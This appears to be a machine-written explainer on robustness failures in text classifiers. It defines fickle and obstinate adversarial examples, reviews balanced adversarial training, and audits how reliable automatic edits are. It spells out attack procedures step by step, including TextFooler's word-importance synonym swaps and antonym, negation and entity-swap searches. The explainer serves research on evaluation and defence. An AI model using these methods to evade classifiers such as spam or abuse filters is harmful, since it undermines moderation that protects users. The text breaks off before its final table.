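# Fickleness, obstinacy and balanced adversarial training in text classifiers

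## Two ways a text classifier can fail on a small edit

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. Examples include spam filters and systems that sort customer complaints by subject or flag abusive comments for a moderator. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from thousands of texts that people have labelled. They often reach 90% accuracy or better on new texts of the same sort, but a small edit can still make them fail in two opposite ways. The classifier may switch to a wrong label when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning. It may also keep its original label when someone changes a word that reverses the meaning, so that a different label is now correct.

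*Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) calls an edited text of the first kind a fickle adversarial example and one of the second kind an obstinate adversarial example. They are called adversarial because people usually find such texts by searching for them deliberately, as an attacker would. Most research has dealt only with fickleness, which is a problem because training that reduces fickleness can increase obstinacy.

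### The tasks and the models

Most of the experiments use one of two tasks. In natural language inference, the input is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The correct label is "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, "contradiction" if it cannot be true, and "neutral" if it could be true or false. For the premise "A man is playing a guitar on a stage", the hypothesis "A man is playing an instrument" is an entailment, "The stage is empty" is a contradiction, and "The man is famous" is neutral. Two large datasets supply such pairs. The premises in SNLI (Stanford Natural Language Inference) are photo captions, while those in MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference) come from a wider range of written and spoken English, including fiction and telephone calls.

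The other task is detecting duplicate questions. The dataset, QQP (Quora Question Pairs), contains pairs of questions from the question-and-answer site Quora, each labeled by whether the two questions have the same meaning.

Both tasks compare two sentences, so they offer many more chances to detect an obstinate classifier than tasks with a single text. If "won" becomes "lost" in a football report, a topic classifier should still output "sport". If the same change occurs in one sentence of a matched pair, the two sentences probably no longer agree, so the correct label changes.

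The classifiers are mostly versions of BERT and RoBERTa. BERT is a neural network that Google released in 2018 after training it to fill in missing words in a large body of English text. Users then "fine-tune" it by training it a little further on labelled examples of their own task. RoBERTa is Facebook's 2019 version of the same design, trained for longer and on more data.

Both models are small and old by the standards of 2026. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) already criticized researchers for using BERT as a baseline when a single graphics processor could fine-tune a larger, better model. The exact percentages in this literature therefore probably don't carry over to current systems, but newer models still show the fickle failure. *Brittlebench* (2026) tested much larger models on altered versions of six multiple-choice benchmarks and found that Claude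 Opus 4.5 lost about as much accuracy as freely downloadable models when the edits changed individual words or added context. Paraphrases written by a language model reduced accuracy comparatively little.

### The definitions

Write $f(x)$ for the label that the classifier gives to a text $x$, and $O(x)$ for the correct label. $O$ is the labelling oracle, which in practice means the judgement of competent human readers. Only texts that the classifier gets right to begin with are of interest, so $f(x) = O(x)$. Let $P(x)$ be a set of allowed edits of $x$ that are supposed to preserve the label, for instance every version of $x$ with a few words swapped for synonyms. Let $C(x)$ be a set of allowed edits that are supposed to change it, for instance every version with one word swapped for its antonym. Then an edited text $\tilde{x}$ is

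- **fickle** if $\tilde{x} \in P(x)$, $O(\tilde{x}) = O(x)$ and $f(\tilde{x}) \neq f(x)$;
- **obstinate** if $\tilde{x} \in C(x)$, $O(\tilde{x}) \neq O(x)$ and $f(\tilde{x}) = f(x)$.

The edit sets keep $\tilde{x}$ close to $x$. Without them, any unrelated text with a different correct label and the same prediction would count as obstinate. The condition on $O$ is still needed because edit sets are imperfect. A synonym swap sometimes changes the meaning, and then the result is not a fickle example, whatever the classifier predicts.

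Suppose a classifier trained on QQP has both failures and receives the question "How do analog and digital signals differ?" and a second question.

| Second question | Correct label | Classifier's label | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the main difference between analog and digital signals? | duplicate | duplicate | none |
| What is the principal difference between analog and digital signals? | duplicate | not duplicate | fickle |
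| What is the main similarity between analog and digital signals? | not duplicate | duplicate | obstinate |

Each edit replaces one word, so the two edited questions are equally far from the original by a crude count of changed words, and only their meaning separates them. Neither edited question is an adversarial example in its own right, because a classifier that labelled both correctly would be neither fickle nor obstinate here.

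The probability a classifier gives its label doesn't always fall when it makes an obstinate error, so low confidence is not a reliable warning. Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, tested a large version of BERT on SQuAD 2.0, a dataset in which the model must either pick out the answer to a question from a passage or output that the passage contains no answer. The model answered 61.1% when asked what percentage of Victorians are Christian, with a probability of 0.92. When the researchers replaced "Christian" with "Girlish", the model gave the same answer with a probability of 0.93. Their search looked specifically for edits that raised the probability of the old answer, so its results don't show how confidence changes on average.

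Fickleness and obstinacy are properties of a pair of texts, the original and the edited one. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) point out in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that, if there is no limit on the size of the edit, the same misclassified text can be an example of either failure, depending on the original. For example, the classifier wrongly marks the "similarity" question in the table as a duplicate, which is obstinacy when the original is the "difference" question. But if the classifier had correctly marked "What is the main resemblance between analog and digital signals?" as not a duplicate, editing that question into the "similarity" question would flip the output without changing the meaning, which is fickleness.

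The other consequence is that, in tasks with more than two labels, some errors after an edit are neither fickle nor obstinate. If an edit turns an entailment into a contradiction and the classifier's output moves from "entailment" to "neutral", the output has changed, as it should, but to the wrong label. A test that checks only for obstinacy will miss this error.

### Why one rate gives no information about the other

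Researchers usually measure each failure by an attack success rate. They take the inputs that a classifier labels correctly, run an automatic search on each for an edit that causes the failure, and report the share of inputs for which the search succeeds. Every classifier has two rates, one for fickle and one for obstinate examples, and lower is better for both.

Any such rate depends heavily on how extensive the search is. Welbl and colleagues used a similar measure, the share of test questions for which their search finds an obstinate edit, excluding questions where the model already outputs "no answer". With a small search, which tried 32 substitute words and changed at most one word, the share was already above 60%. A larger search raised it to 95% for the same classifier. A success rate is therefore mainly useful for comparing classifiers tested with the same search, and even then it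 is reliable only if the edited texts are labelled correctly. Some of the "changed" questions in this study turned out to have the same answer as before.

A classifier that outputs "duplicate" for every pair of questions has a fickle success rate of zero, because no edit can change its output. For the same reason, every edit that changes the correct label produces an obstinate example, so the classifier's obstinate success rate is 100% wherever such an edit exists. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, use this constant classifier to argue that describing a robust model requires measuring invariance as well as accuracy and sensitivity. The opposite extreme, in a task with two labels, is a classifier that memorises the correct labels of the original test inputs and switches to the other label after any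 edit, which makes it always fickle and never obstinate.

Neither of these classifiers is likely to be deployed. The constant classifier is right only as often as its one label is, so ordinary accuracy would expose it at once. But the same paper has a second construction that accuracy does not expose. Points lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3, and the task is to tell which sphere a point is on. The classifier computes a point's distance from the centre using only 490 of its coordinates, then compares the result with a threshold. It scores nearly 100% on ordinary test points because the ten missing coordinates usually contribute very little to the distance.

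An attacker can exploit the ten coordinates that the classifier ignores in two ways. To make a fickle example, the attacker starts with a point on the outer sphere and moves it around that sphere until enough of its length lies in those coordinates. The distance that the classifier computes shrinks, and the output flips to "inner" although the point never left the outer sphere. To make an obstinate example, the attacker starts with a point on the inner sphere and adds length in the ten coordinates until the point reaches the outer sphere. The computed distance doesn't change, so the output is still "inner". Neither attack works from the other sphere, so someone who tested this classifier only for fickleness, and happened to draw mostly inner points, would conclude that it was very robust.

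The construction uses spheres rather than sentences, so it can't show how often real text classifiers are in this position. It does show that high accuracy and a low rate of one failure don't determine the rate of the other.

The standard remedy for either failure is adversarial training, which trains the classifier on inputs altered to make it fail. Some methods alter the text itself, and others alter the vectors the network computes from it. Fickle examples are easy to use because the edited text keeps its old label and can be added directly to the training data. An obstinate example needs either a new label or some other signal that the old one is now wrong. If training uses only edits that preserve the label, every added example rewards the classifier for keeping its output the same after an edit, and it can learn which words matter only from the original examples.

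### How the failures got their names

The literature has at least four pairs of names for these failures, and the pairs don't match exactly. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) contrasted "oversensitive" image classifiers, which change their output because of imperceptible noise, with "overstable" reading systems, which fail to distinguish sentences that share many words but differ in meaning. Their attack adds a distracting sentence to the end of a passage. When asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, one system correctly answered John Elway. Its answer changed to Jeff Dean after Jia and Liang added a sentence about a quarterback of that name who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". Across sixteen published systems, such sentences cut the average F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, from 75%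 to 36%.

Here the correct answer stayed the same and the prediction changed. That is a fickle failure by the 2022 definitions, but Jia and Liang presented it as the main example of overstability. They named the failure after its presumed cause (the system treats a near-match as a match), whereas the later definitions depend only on whether the label and the prediction change. The discrepancy has caused confusion. Welbl and colleagues, who called the obstinate failure "undersensitivity", listed the same distracting sentences among the attacks that reveal *over*sensitivity.

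Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, kept the older words but tied them to the edit. "Should-Not-Change" edits, such as paraphrases and grammar mistakes, ought to leave a dialogue system's reply alone. "Should-Change" edits ought to alter it, as when "You need to install Ubuntu" becomes "You need to uninstall Ubuntu". One of the systems they tested, built for technical-support chats, showed both weaknesses at once. They scored its replies by how well the technical verbs matched those in the original human reply, and on unedited inputs it got 5.94 out of 100. Machine-made paraphrases of the input pulled the score down to 4.25, although the reply should have stayed the same. Negating the main verb left it at 6.06, although this time the reply should have changed and the score should have fallen. (These are very low scores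 to begin with, so the comparison is suggestive at best.)

In the same year, Jacobsen and colleagues, working on images, distinguished "perturbation-based" from "invariance-based" adversarial examples and added the oracle to the definitions. Chen and colleagues adopted the distinction in 2022. They observe that most work uses "adversarial example" only for the kind that preserves the label, so they gave each kind a new name. Another advantage of the new names is that nobody had already used them for something else.

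Other researchers have only partly adopted these terms. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) uses "obstinate", but Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024) used the term "semantic sensitivity" when they measured how much natural language inference models degrade under variations that keep the meaning. They found average losses of 12.92% on familiar kinds of data and 23.71% on unfamiliar ones. For large language models, the usual term is now "prompt sensitivity", which *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) applies to models that give different outputs for prompts with the same meaning. "Oversensitivity" also has a new meaning. *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025) uses it for a model's refusal of harmless requests because they look harmful, which can happen without any edit to the text.

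## Making the two kinds of edit, and checking their labels

Automatic searches for fickle and obstinate examples use the classifier's output, but they have no way to look up the correct label of an edited text. They rely on assumptions, for example that substituting a synonym preserves the correct label or that substituting an antonym changes it. When people have checked samples of the edits, they have often found such assumptions to be wrong.

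### The synonym attack

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, on which many later synonym attacks build. The attacker needs only the probability the classifier gives to each label, not access to its internals. Starting from a correctly classified text, TextFooler works as follows.

1. It deletes each word in turn and measures how far the probability of the correct label falls. If $x$ is the text, $y$ its correct label, $F_y$ the probability of that label and $x_{\setminus i}$ the text without its $i$-th word, the importance of the word is $I_i = F_y(x) - F_y(x_{\setminus i})$. If the deletion alone flips the prediction to another label, TextFooler adds the rise in that label's probability.
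2. It sorts the words by importance and skips "stop words" such as "the" and "when", because replacing them would wreck the grammar.
3. For the most important word, it collects up to 50 candidates. These are the nearest words by cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction), using word vectors that other researchers had adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart.
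4. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech from the original word.
5. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and compares the new text with the old one, using a network that turns sentences into vectors. If the similarity is below a threshold, it discards the candidate.
6. If any surviving candidate flips the prediction, the attack ends with whichever of these keeps the text most similar to the original. If none does, TextFooler keeps the candidate that lowers the probability of the correct label the most, and moves on to the next word.

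In one successful example from SNLI, the attack changed "The child is at the beach" to "The youngster is at the shore". Across 1,000 SNLI pairs, it cut BERT's accuracy from 89.4% to 4.0%, changing 18.5% of the words on average and using about 60 queries per pair. Ranking words by importance matters a lot, since accuracy fell only to 59.2% when Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words chosen at random.

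The synonym attack that Chen and colleagues used follows the same procedure, with a minimum similarity of 0.8 between word vectors and no limit on the number of replaced words. It can produce ungrammatical text. In one MNLI example, it changed "employers" to "employer" in the premise, and changed the hypothesis from "Employers have continued to operate motor vehicles" to "Employers have incessant to operate motor vehicles". These edits changed BERT's prediction from "entailment" to "neutral".

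### The antonym attack and negation edits

For obstinate examples, Chen and colleagues took antonyms from WordNet, a hand-built database that sorts English words by sense and lists their synonyms and antonyms. The attack again ranks words by importance and matches the part of speech, but it replaces only one word and succeeds if the prediction stays the same. In the example about employers, it replaced "Employers" in the original hypothesis with "employee". BERT still output "entailment", and the probability rose from 99.3% to 99.5%.

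The attack may replace only one word because a second reversal can cancel the first. Changing "remembered" to "forgot" in "He remembered to lock the door" reverses what the sentence implies, but also changing "lock" to "unlock" gives "He forgot to unlock the door", which again implies that the door is locked.

Chen and colleagues also left out two groups of inputs where replacing a word with its antonym would probably not change the label. The first group is the neutral pairs in MNLI. In the earlier example about the guitarist, "The man is unknown" is just as neutral as "The man is famous". The second is the non-duplicate pairs in QQP, because replacing one word with its antonym in one of two unrelated questions is very unlikely to make them mean the same thing.

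The assumption is still unreliable for the pairs that remain. "A woman is sleeping" contradicts the premise about the guitarist, and so does "A man is sleeping". Entailment can also survive a swap. In an example from Chen and colleagues, "The weather is great, we should go out and have fun" entails "we should have some outdoor activities", and it still does when "bad" replaces "great", because the recommendation is in the second half of the sentence. They write that antonym swaps change the meaning most of the time, but they report no human check of the labels, so nobody knows how much their antonym success rates are inflated.

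They tried a third task, detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages, with obstinate edits that added or removed toxic words. They dropped the task because adding toxic words succeeded almost 100% of the time, which was too often to measure a tradeoff.

Chen and colleagues used negation as a second obstinate attack. It adds a negation, changing "I can do it" to "I can't do it", or deletes one, changing "I am not going" to "I am going". This works on almost any sentence with a verb, whereas many words have no antonym. But the correct label may stay the same if the edit negates only the verb in a side remark.

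### Swapping words and names in questions

In reading comprehension, almost any substantial change to a question should make the old answer wrong, so Welbl and colleagues did not use antonyms and required only that a replacement be of the same type as the original. One version of their attack swaps words with the same part of speech, turning "Who patronized the monks in Italy?" into "Who betrayed the monks in Italy?" The other swaps named entities of the same type, such as replacing "Italy" with "Las Vegas". The replacements came from Wikipedia paragraphs in the training data, which supplied on average 2,337 words for each part-of-speech tag and 5,126 names for each entity type.

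The condition for success is stricter than in the antonym attack. If $\hat{y}$ is the model's original answer, $x$ the original input and $x'$ the edited one, the attack needs

$$P(\hat{y} \mid x') > P(\hat{y} \mid x).$$

The model must keep its answer and also give it a higher probability after the edit. The second requirement excludes cases where the model keeps its answer but with a much lower probability, since the edit then had part of the effect it should have.

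Swapping several words gives too many combinations to try them all, so Welbl and colleagues used beam search, which keeps only a few promising options at each step. In each round, the search tries up to $\eta$ randomly drawn replacements on each question it has kept, then keeps the five edited questions with the largest rise in probability. It stops at the first success or after $\rho$ rounds. It therefore needs at most $5\rho\eta$ runs of the model per question, which is 7,680 with $\rho = 6$ and $\eta = 256$.

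The success rates given earlier for BERT on SQuAD 2.0, from just above 60% to 95%, are for part-of-speech swaps. Entity swaps succeeded less often. A small search, with one swap and 32 candidates, succeeded on 34% of questions, and the largest search succeeded on 54.7%. On SQuAD 1.1, which has no unanswerable questions, even the small entity search succeeded on 70%. Training on unanswerable questions therefore seems to help, although a model trained on SQuAD 1.1 has never learned to output "no answer", so it is unclear what it should have done.

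The vulnerability seems to come partly from the questions themselves. RoBERTa failed on only 34.5% of them under the largest entity search, but BERT failed on 90.7% of the questions where RoBERTa did. Before the attack, the model also gave its answer a lower average probability on the questions where attacks worked (72.9%) than on the others (83.8%).

Welbl and colleagues then inspected 100 successful attacks of each type, all from the largest search.

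| What the inspection found | Part-of-speech swaps | Entity swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Valid: the question now has a different answer or none | 51% | 84% |
| Syntax error | 10% | 6% |
| Incoherent meaning | 24% | 5% |
| Same correct answer as before | 15% | 5% |

Only the edits in the last row are clearly mislabelled, since the model was right to keep its answer. The incoherent edits are harder to judge. For example, "What scorer did the case go before the supreme court?" has no correct answer, so "no answer" would be the best output, but nobody would ask that question.

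Counting only valid edits closes most of the gap between the two attacks' success rates. If the 95% rate for part-of-speech swaps comes from the same search settings as the inspected sample, about 48% of questions (0.95 × 0.51) had a valid successful attack, against about 46% (0.547 × 0.84) for entity swaps. Both are lower bounds, because the search stops at its first success and may have missed a valid edit further on. With only 100 edits inspected per type, either estimate could also be off by several points.

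### Audits of the synonym attacks

Early papers on synonym attacks included human checks with reassuring results. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) used an algorithm that combines edited texts over many generations and keeps the most damaging ones, and it reported that people still classified the results correctly and found them similar to the originals. Jin and colleagues asked two native speakers to classify a shuffled mix of original and edited texts. The labels for the two versions agreed in 92% of cases for movie reviews and 85% for SNLI. Some of the disagreement would probably occur without any edit, because people don't always agree on inference labels. But Jin and colleagues also describe an edit that does change the label. The premise "a kid with red hat is running" entails "a kid is running", but replacing "kid" with "girl" in the second sentence changes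 the label to neutral.

Later audits were much less favourable. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) compared several attacks and found that the altered texts were often unnatural and often no longer fit their original labels. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) audited both TextFooler and the 2018 attack. They drew 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset, and ten crowd workers rated each one. The workers saw the two texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated whether the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the 2018 attack 2.70, both well short of 4 ("agree").

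The wording of the question explains part of the difference from the earlier results. Jin and colleagues asked whether the two sentences were similar, and their edits scored 0.86 to 0.91 out of 1. Morris and colleagues point out that people tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ.

They then built a stricter version of TextFooler. It requires a similarity of at least 0.9 between swapped words. They list the original's minimum as 0.5, though Jin and colleagues give 0.7. The stricter version also requires a similarity of 0.98 between whole texts, measured by a different sentence encoder, and runs a grammar checker. Average ratings rose to about 4, and the attack mostly stopped working. The table gives success rates against BERT on three sets of reviews and two inference datasets.

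| Attack | IMDb | Yelp | Movie Review | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Stricter version | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |

The limit on word similarity caused most of this drop. Without it, the success rate on MNLI went back up to 82.7%. Some of the lost successes may have been valid, because a strict filter also throws out good swaps. The successes that remain include clear cases of fickleness. For example, BERT changed its label for "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" when "films" replaced "film".

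Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, reached a harsher verdict by rating single word swaps instead of whole texts. They showed crowd workers 100 swaps from each of four attacks on BERT, each with its surrounding words, and asked on a seven-point scale whether the swap preserved the meaning. The share rated above 5 ("somewhat agree") was 24% for TextFooler and 13% for PWWS, which takes its candidates from WordNet. It was only 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE, which use BERT to suggest words that fit the context but may differ in meaning from the original.

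From these ratings they estimated that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks do not preserve the meaning. The estimate treats an attack as valid only if every swap in it is valid, and treats the swaps as independent. If $p(i)$ is the share of attacks that change $i$ words and $v$ is the share of valid swaps, the share of valid attacks is roughly

$$\sum_i p(i)\, v^i .$$

With $v = 0.24$, an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid. The chance falls to about 6% with two words and about 1% with three.

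So the result depends heavily on how many attacks change a single word. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024) reports that 17% of TextFooler's successful attacks against BERT changed only one word on AG News, a dataset of news stories sorted by topic that Hauser and colleagues also used. These alone would contribute 0.17 × 0.24, or about 4%, which is roughly Hauser and colleagues' whole estimate for TextFooler. On short movie reviews the share was 49%, so the same calculation gives about 12% before counting any attacks that change more words. The 96% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to datasets of short texts.

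More importantly, Hauser and colleagues asked about meaning, whereas the definition of a fickle example depends on the label. Many edits change a news story's meaning but not its topic. Such an edit is still a valid fickle example if it changes the classifier's output, so this audit alone does not show that BERT is robust. Jin and colleagues asked people for labels, which is more relevant, but they checked only 200 edited texts, with two judges each.

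Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, looked for the cause of the bad swaps. WordNet lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word, but PWWS uses synonyms from every sense. In "I highly recommend it", "commend" could reasonably replace "recommend", but "urge" is a synonym only in a different sense, as in urging someone not to travel. Chiang and Lee classified 26,600 swaps that PWWS had made in AG News stories. Only 20.2% used a synonym in the right sense, while 75.4% used one from the wrong sense and 3.8% just changed the form of the word.

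Other ways of finding candidates did even worse. The 30 nearest words in the kind of vectors that TextFooler uses included, on average, 0.22 synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 in a wrong sense. When BERT filled in the blank, its candidates included an average of 0.08 right-sense synonyms and 0.06 antonyms. These counts probably understate the number of usable candidates, since WordNet is incomplete and an automatic tool decided which sense each word had. Still, most of the remaining candidates that Chiang and Lee looked at were unrelated words.

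The filters don't reliably remove the bad candidates. The adjusted word vectors separate antonyms from synonyms almost perfectly, but they are poor at separating synonyms that fit the word's sense in the sentence from those that don't. The sentence encoder is worse. In Chiang and Lee's tests, replacing words with antonyms lowered its similarity score about as much as replacing them with synonyms. Replacing them with random common words still left the score at roughly 0.8 or above, and attacks often set the threshold at about 0.85 or lower. An attack that takes candidates from BERT and relies on a sentence encoder can therefore swap in an antonym, flip the prediction, and record the result as fickleness.

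### How wrong labels distort the two rates

Even a perfect classifier would be recorded as failing on some examples from each attack. Morris and colleagues give an example in which TextFooler changed a review that praised "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into one about "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's output changed from positive to negative, which was counted as a successful attack, but most readers would probably call the new text negative too. The antonym attack can instead produce an edit that doesn't change the correct label. If "The weather is bad" leaves the entailment intact, a classifier that correctly keeps its label is counted as obstinate.

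Mislabelled edits thus raise both rates. The fickle rate goes up when a classifier correctly responds to a real change in meaning, and the obstinate rate goes up when it correctly ignores an irrelevant edit.

Mislabelled edits can inflate an attack's success rate by more than their share of all edits would suggest. An attack tries many edits and stops at the first one the classifier appears to get wrong, so a single mislabelled edit among hundreds can produce a false success. The problem grows as classifiers improve, because there are fewer real errors to find and mislabelled edits account for more of the recorded successes.

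Testing two classifiers with the same search doesn't necessarily cancel the error from wrong-sense swaps. If one classifier has been trained to keep the same output for every swap on a synonym list, it has also learned to ignore the wrong-sense words on that list. Its fickle rate will fall partly because it ignores those words and partly because it handles true synonyms better.

### Contrast sets

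The more laborious way to get reliable labels is to have people write the edits. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) did this for ten datasets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. Researchers who knew each dataset well, mostly its creators, made small changes to test examples that usually changed the correct label. For example, they changed "worn" to "banned" in "Should uniforms be worn at school", so that an argument against uniforms became an argument for the claim. They did not look at any model's output while editing, to avoid biasing the edits towards one model's weaknesses.

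An original example and its edited versions form a contrast set. Gardner and colleagues' main measure, contrast consistency, is the share of sets in which the model gets everything right. For $n$ sets $K_1, \dots, K_n$, each including its original,

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[ f(x') = O(x') \text{ for every } x' \in K_j \right],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The constant classifier would score zero on any set that contains two different correct labels.

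Most manual edits took one to three minutes each, so 1,000 examples would take about 17 to 50 hours. Edits to grammatical parse trees took 15 minutes each. TextFooler needs no human labour once it is set up, which is why most training methods use automatic edits.

The drop in performance varied a lot between datasets. On IMDb movie reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original test set to 84.2% on the edited reviews, with a consistency of 77.8%. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 86.1% to 71.1%, with a consistency of 59.0%. On NLVR2, where the model must tell whether a sentence about two photographs is true, consistency was only 30.1%. These numbers aren't directly comparable, partly because a larger set gives a model more chances to fail.

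To check that the edited examples were not harder or badly labelled, some of the researchers answered at least 100 original examples and their edited versions from each of four datasets, leaving out any they had written themselves. On IMDb, they scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions. The largest gap was on Quoref, a reading comprehension dataset, where their score fell from 95.2 to 88.4. The human-written edits were not perfect either, but their labels were far more reliable than those of most automatic edits.

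The IMDb results also allow a rough estimate of obstinacy, because that dataset has two labels and one edit per set. If BERT was right on 93.8% of the originals in the contrast sets and on both versions in 77.8% of sets, then it failed on about 17% of the edits to reviews that it had classified correctly. This is much lower than the rates from antonym attacks on BERT, but the tasks differ, and the people writing the edits weren't searching for failures.

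Contrast consistency can also miss errors. In a task with two labels, the classifier described earlier, which switches its label after any edit, would get a perfect score if every edit changed the correct label. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge more generally that contrast sets can show that a model is wrong near an example, but not that it is right, because nobody can write every possible edit.

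### Edits written and judged by language models

Gardner and colleagues recommended human editors because a program that can reliably edit a text so that its label changes usually has to be able to do the task already. Large language models can now do many of these tasks, so writing edits takes little effort and checking them is the harder part. Researchers increasingly use language models for the checking too.

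The checker can be much too lenient. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, had language models reword texts and then score how similar the new versions were to the originals. When they checked the scores by hand, they found that a Llama model had given high scores to versions that kept only fragments of the original.

Tran (2026), in *perturber*, measured validity across a much wider range of edits. The software offers 68 edits in 11 families, most of which are meant to preserve meaning. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters compared 313 original and edited texts. It judged the meaning unchanged in all cases for formatting, padding and notation edits, but in only 74% of cases for word-level edits such as typos and synonyms. As a control, Tran included edits that deliberately add or change content. The model judged the meaning unchanged in 15% of these, against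 an average of 67% for the edits meant to preserve it. The model can therefore tell the two groups apart on average, but its individual verdicts can be odd. For example, it accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that began "Why did the capital of France".

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) uses a stricter procedure. The paper tests probes, which are simple formulas that read a concept such as sentiment off a language model's internal vectors. Each edit had to change one attribute of a text while leaving the label of interest unchanged. A language model wrote the edits, and two models, one of which had written the edits, judged each pair without being told which version had been edited. An edit counted only if both judges found the label unchanged and no other serious fault.

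The judges accepted 93% of edits that changed the gender of the person in a short biography, and 68% of those that added or removed a first-person reference in a product review. They accepted only 58% of edits that added or removed a negation while keeping the opinion the same, such as replacing "doesn't work" with "fails".

These rates can overstate or understate how many edits are valid. Two language models reread the accepted negation edits and found faults in 12% to 22% of them, including changes to the opinion or its strength. But the judges accepted only 41% of 210 restaurant-review edits that people had written, even though human labels already showed that those edits had changed the right attribute and left the other alone. The two judges agreed only poorly to moderately with each other.

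## Why resisting one failure can cause the other

The two goals would still conflict even if the labels were reliable. If training makes a classifier give the same output for every text close to the original, it will misclassify any nearby text that has a different correct label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues developed this argument for image classifiers in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). Chen and colleagues later used it to explain why training against fickleness made their text classifiers more obstinate.

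### No single radius avoids both failures

Adversarial training on images usually relies on a distance $d$ between inputs and a radius $\varepsilon$. It trains the classifier to give the same label to everything within $\varepsilon$ of a training example. Tramèr and colleagues call the distance aligned with the labelling oracle $O$ if, for every input $x$, all inputs with the same correct label are nearer to $x$ than all inputs with a different one:

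$$d(x, x_1) < d(x, x_2) \quad \text{whenever } O(x_1) = O(x) \text{ and } O(x_2) \neq O(x).$$

A single exception is enough for distance-oracle misalignment. Suppose $x_1$ has the same correct label as $x$, while $x_2$ has a different correct label but is nearer to $x$. Any radius around $x$ that includes $x_1$ also includes $x_2$, so a classifier that is stable within that radius wrongly gives $x_2$ the same label as $x$, which is an obstinate failure. Any radius that excludes $x_2$ also excludes $x_1$, so nothing in the training stops the classifier from changing its output for $x_1$, which would be a fickle failure.

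For example, suppose a classifier sorts restaurant reviews by whether they describe prices as high or low, and the original text is "The food here is expensive". The distances in this table are invented.

| Radius of enforced stability | "The food here is pricey" (distance 0.10) | "The food here is inexpensive" (distance 0.15) | "You will pay a lot to eat here" (distance 0.40) |
|---|---|---|---|
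| 0.05 | may be fickle | may be correct | may be fickle |
| 0.12 | correct | may be correct | may be fickle |
| 0.20 | correct | obstinate | may be fickle |
| 0.45 | correct | obstinate | correct |

At a radius of 0.20, both failures are possible at once. A perfect classifier would label all three edited texts correctly, but it would not be stable within that radius. The argument therefore shows that enforcing stability within a fixed radius cannot rule out both failures, not that every classifier must fail in one of the two ways.

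Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a fully aligned distance, which would solve the problem, is as hard as solving the classification task. Someone with such a distance could store one correctly labelled example for each label, then give every new text the label of the nearest stored example. This would always be right, because alignment guarantees that the stored example with the text's own label is nearer than the others. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier can build an aligned distance by setting it to 0 between texts with the same label and 1 between texts with different labels.

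The lemma concerns only full alignment, which is very demanding. Every review that mentions high prices would have to be nearer to "The food here is expensive" than any review that mentions low prices, however differently worded. Adversarial training only needs a distance that correctly orders the small edits around each training example, and the lemma doesn't show that such a distance is equally hard to find. The lemma also allows for a radius so small that no edit within it changes the true label. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the two failures are then well separated, since obstinate examples exist only outside the radius.

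### Robust digit classifiers that disagree with people

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits. MNIST is very easy by modern standards, but they chose it because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had trained classifiers to withstand large changes.

The automatic attack starts with an image of one digit and finds the closest training image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations, shifts and similar adjustments. It then alters the original to look more like that image. One version tries to change as few pixels as possible. The other may change every pixel, but none by more than 0.3 or 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of edited and untouched images, and an edit counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed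 on a new digit.

The version that changes few pixels succeeded on 55 of 100 images, changing about 26 of 784 pixels on average. The other version succeeded on 21% of images with a limit of 0.3 and on 37% with a limit of 0.4. Editing by hand succeeded on 88% at the 0.4 limit.

The table compares three classifiers on both failures. "Fickle attack" is the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly when an attacker tries to flip its output. "Agreement with people" is the share of successful label-changing edits for which the classifier gives the new label.

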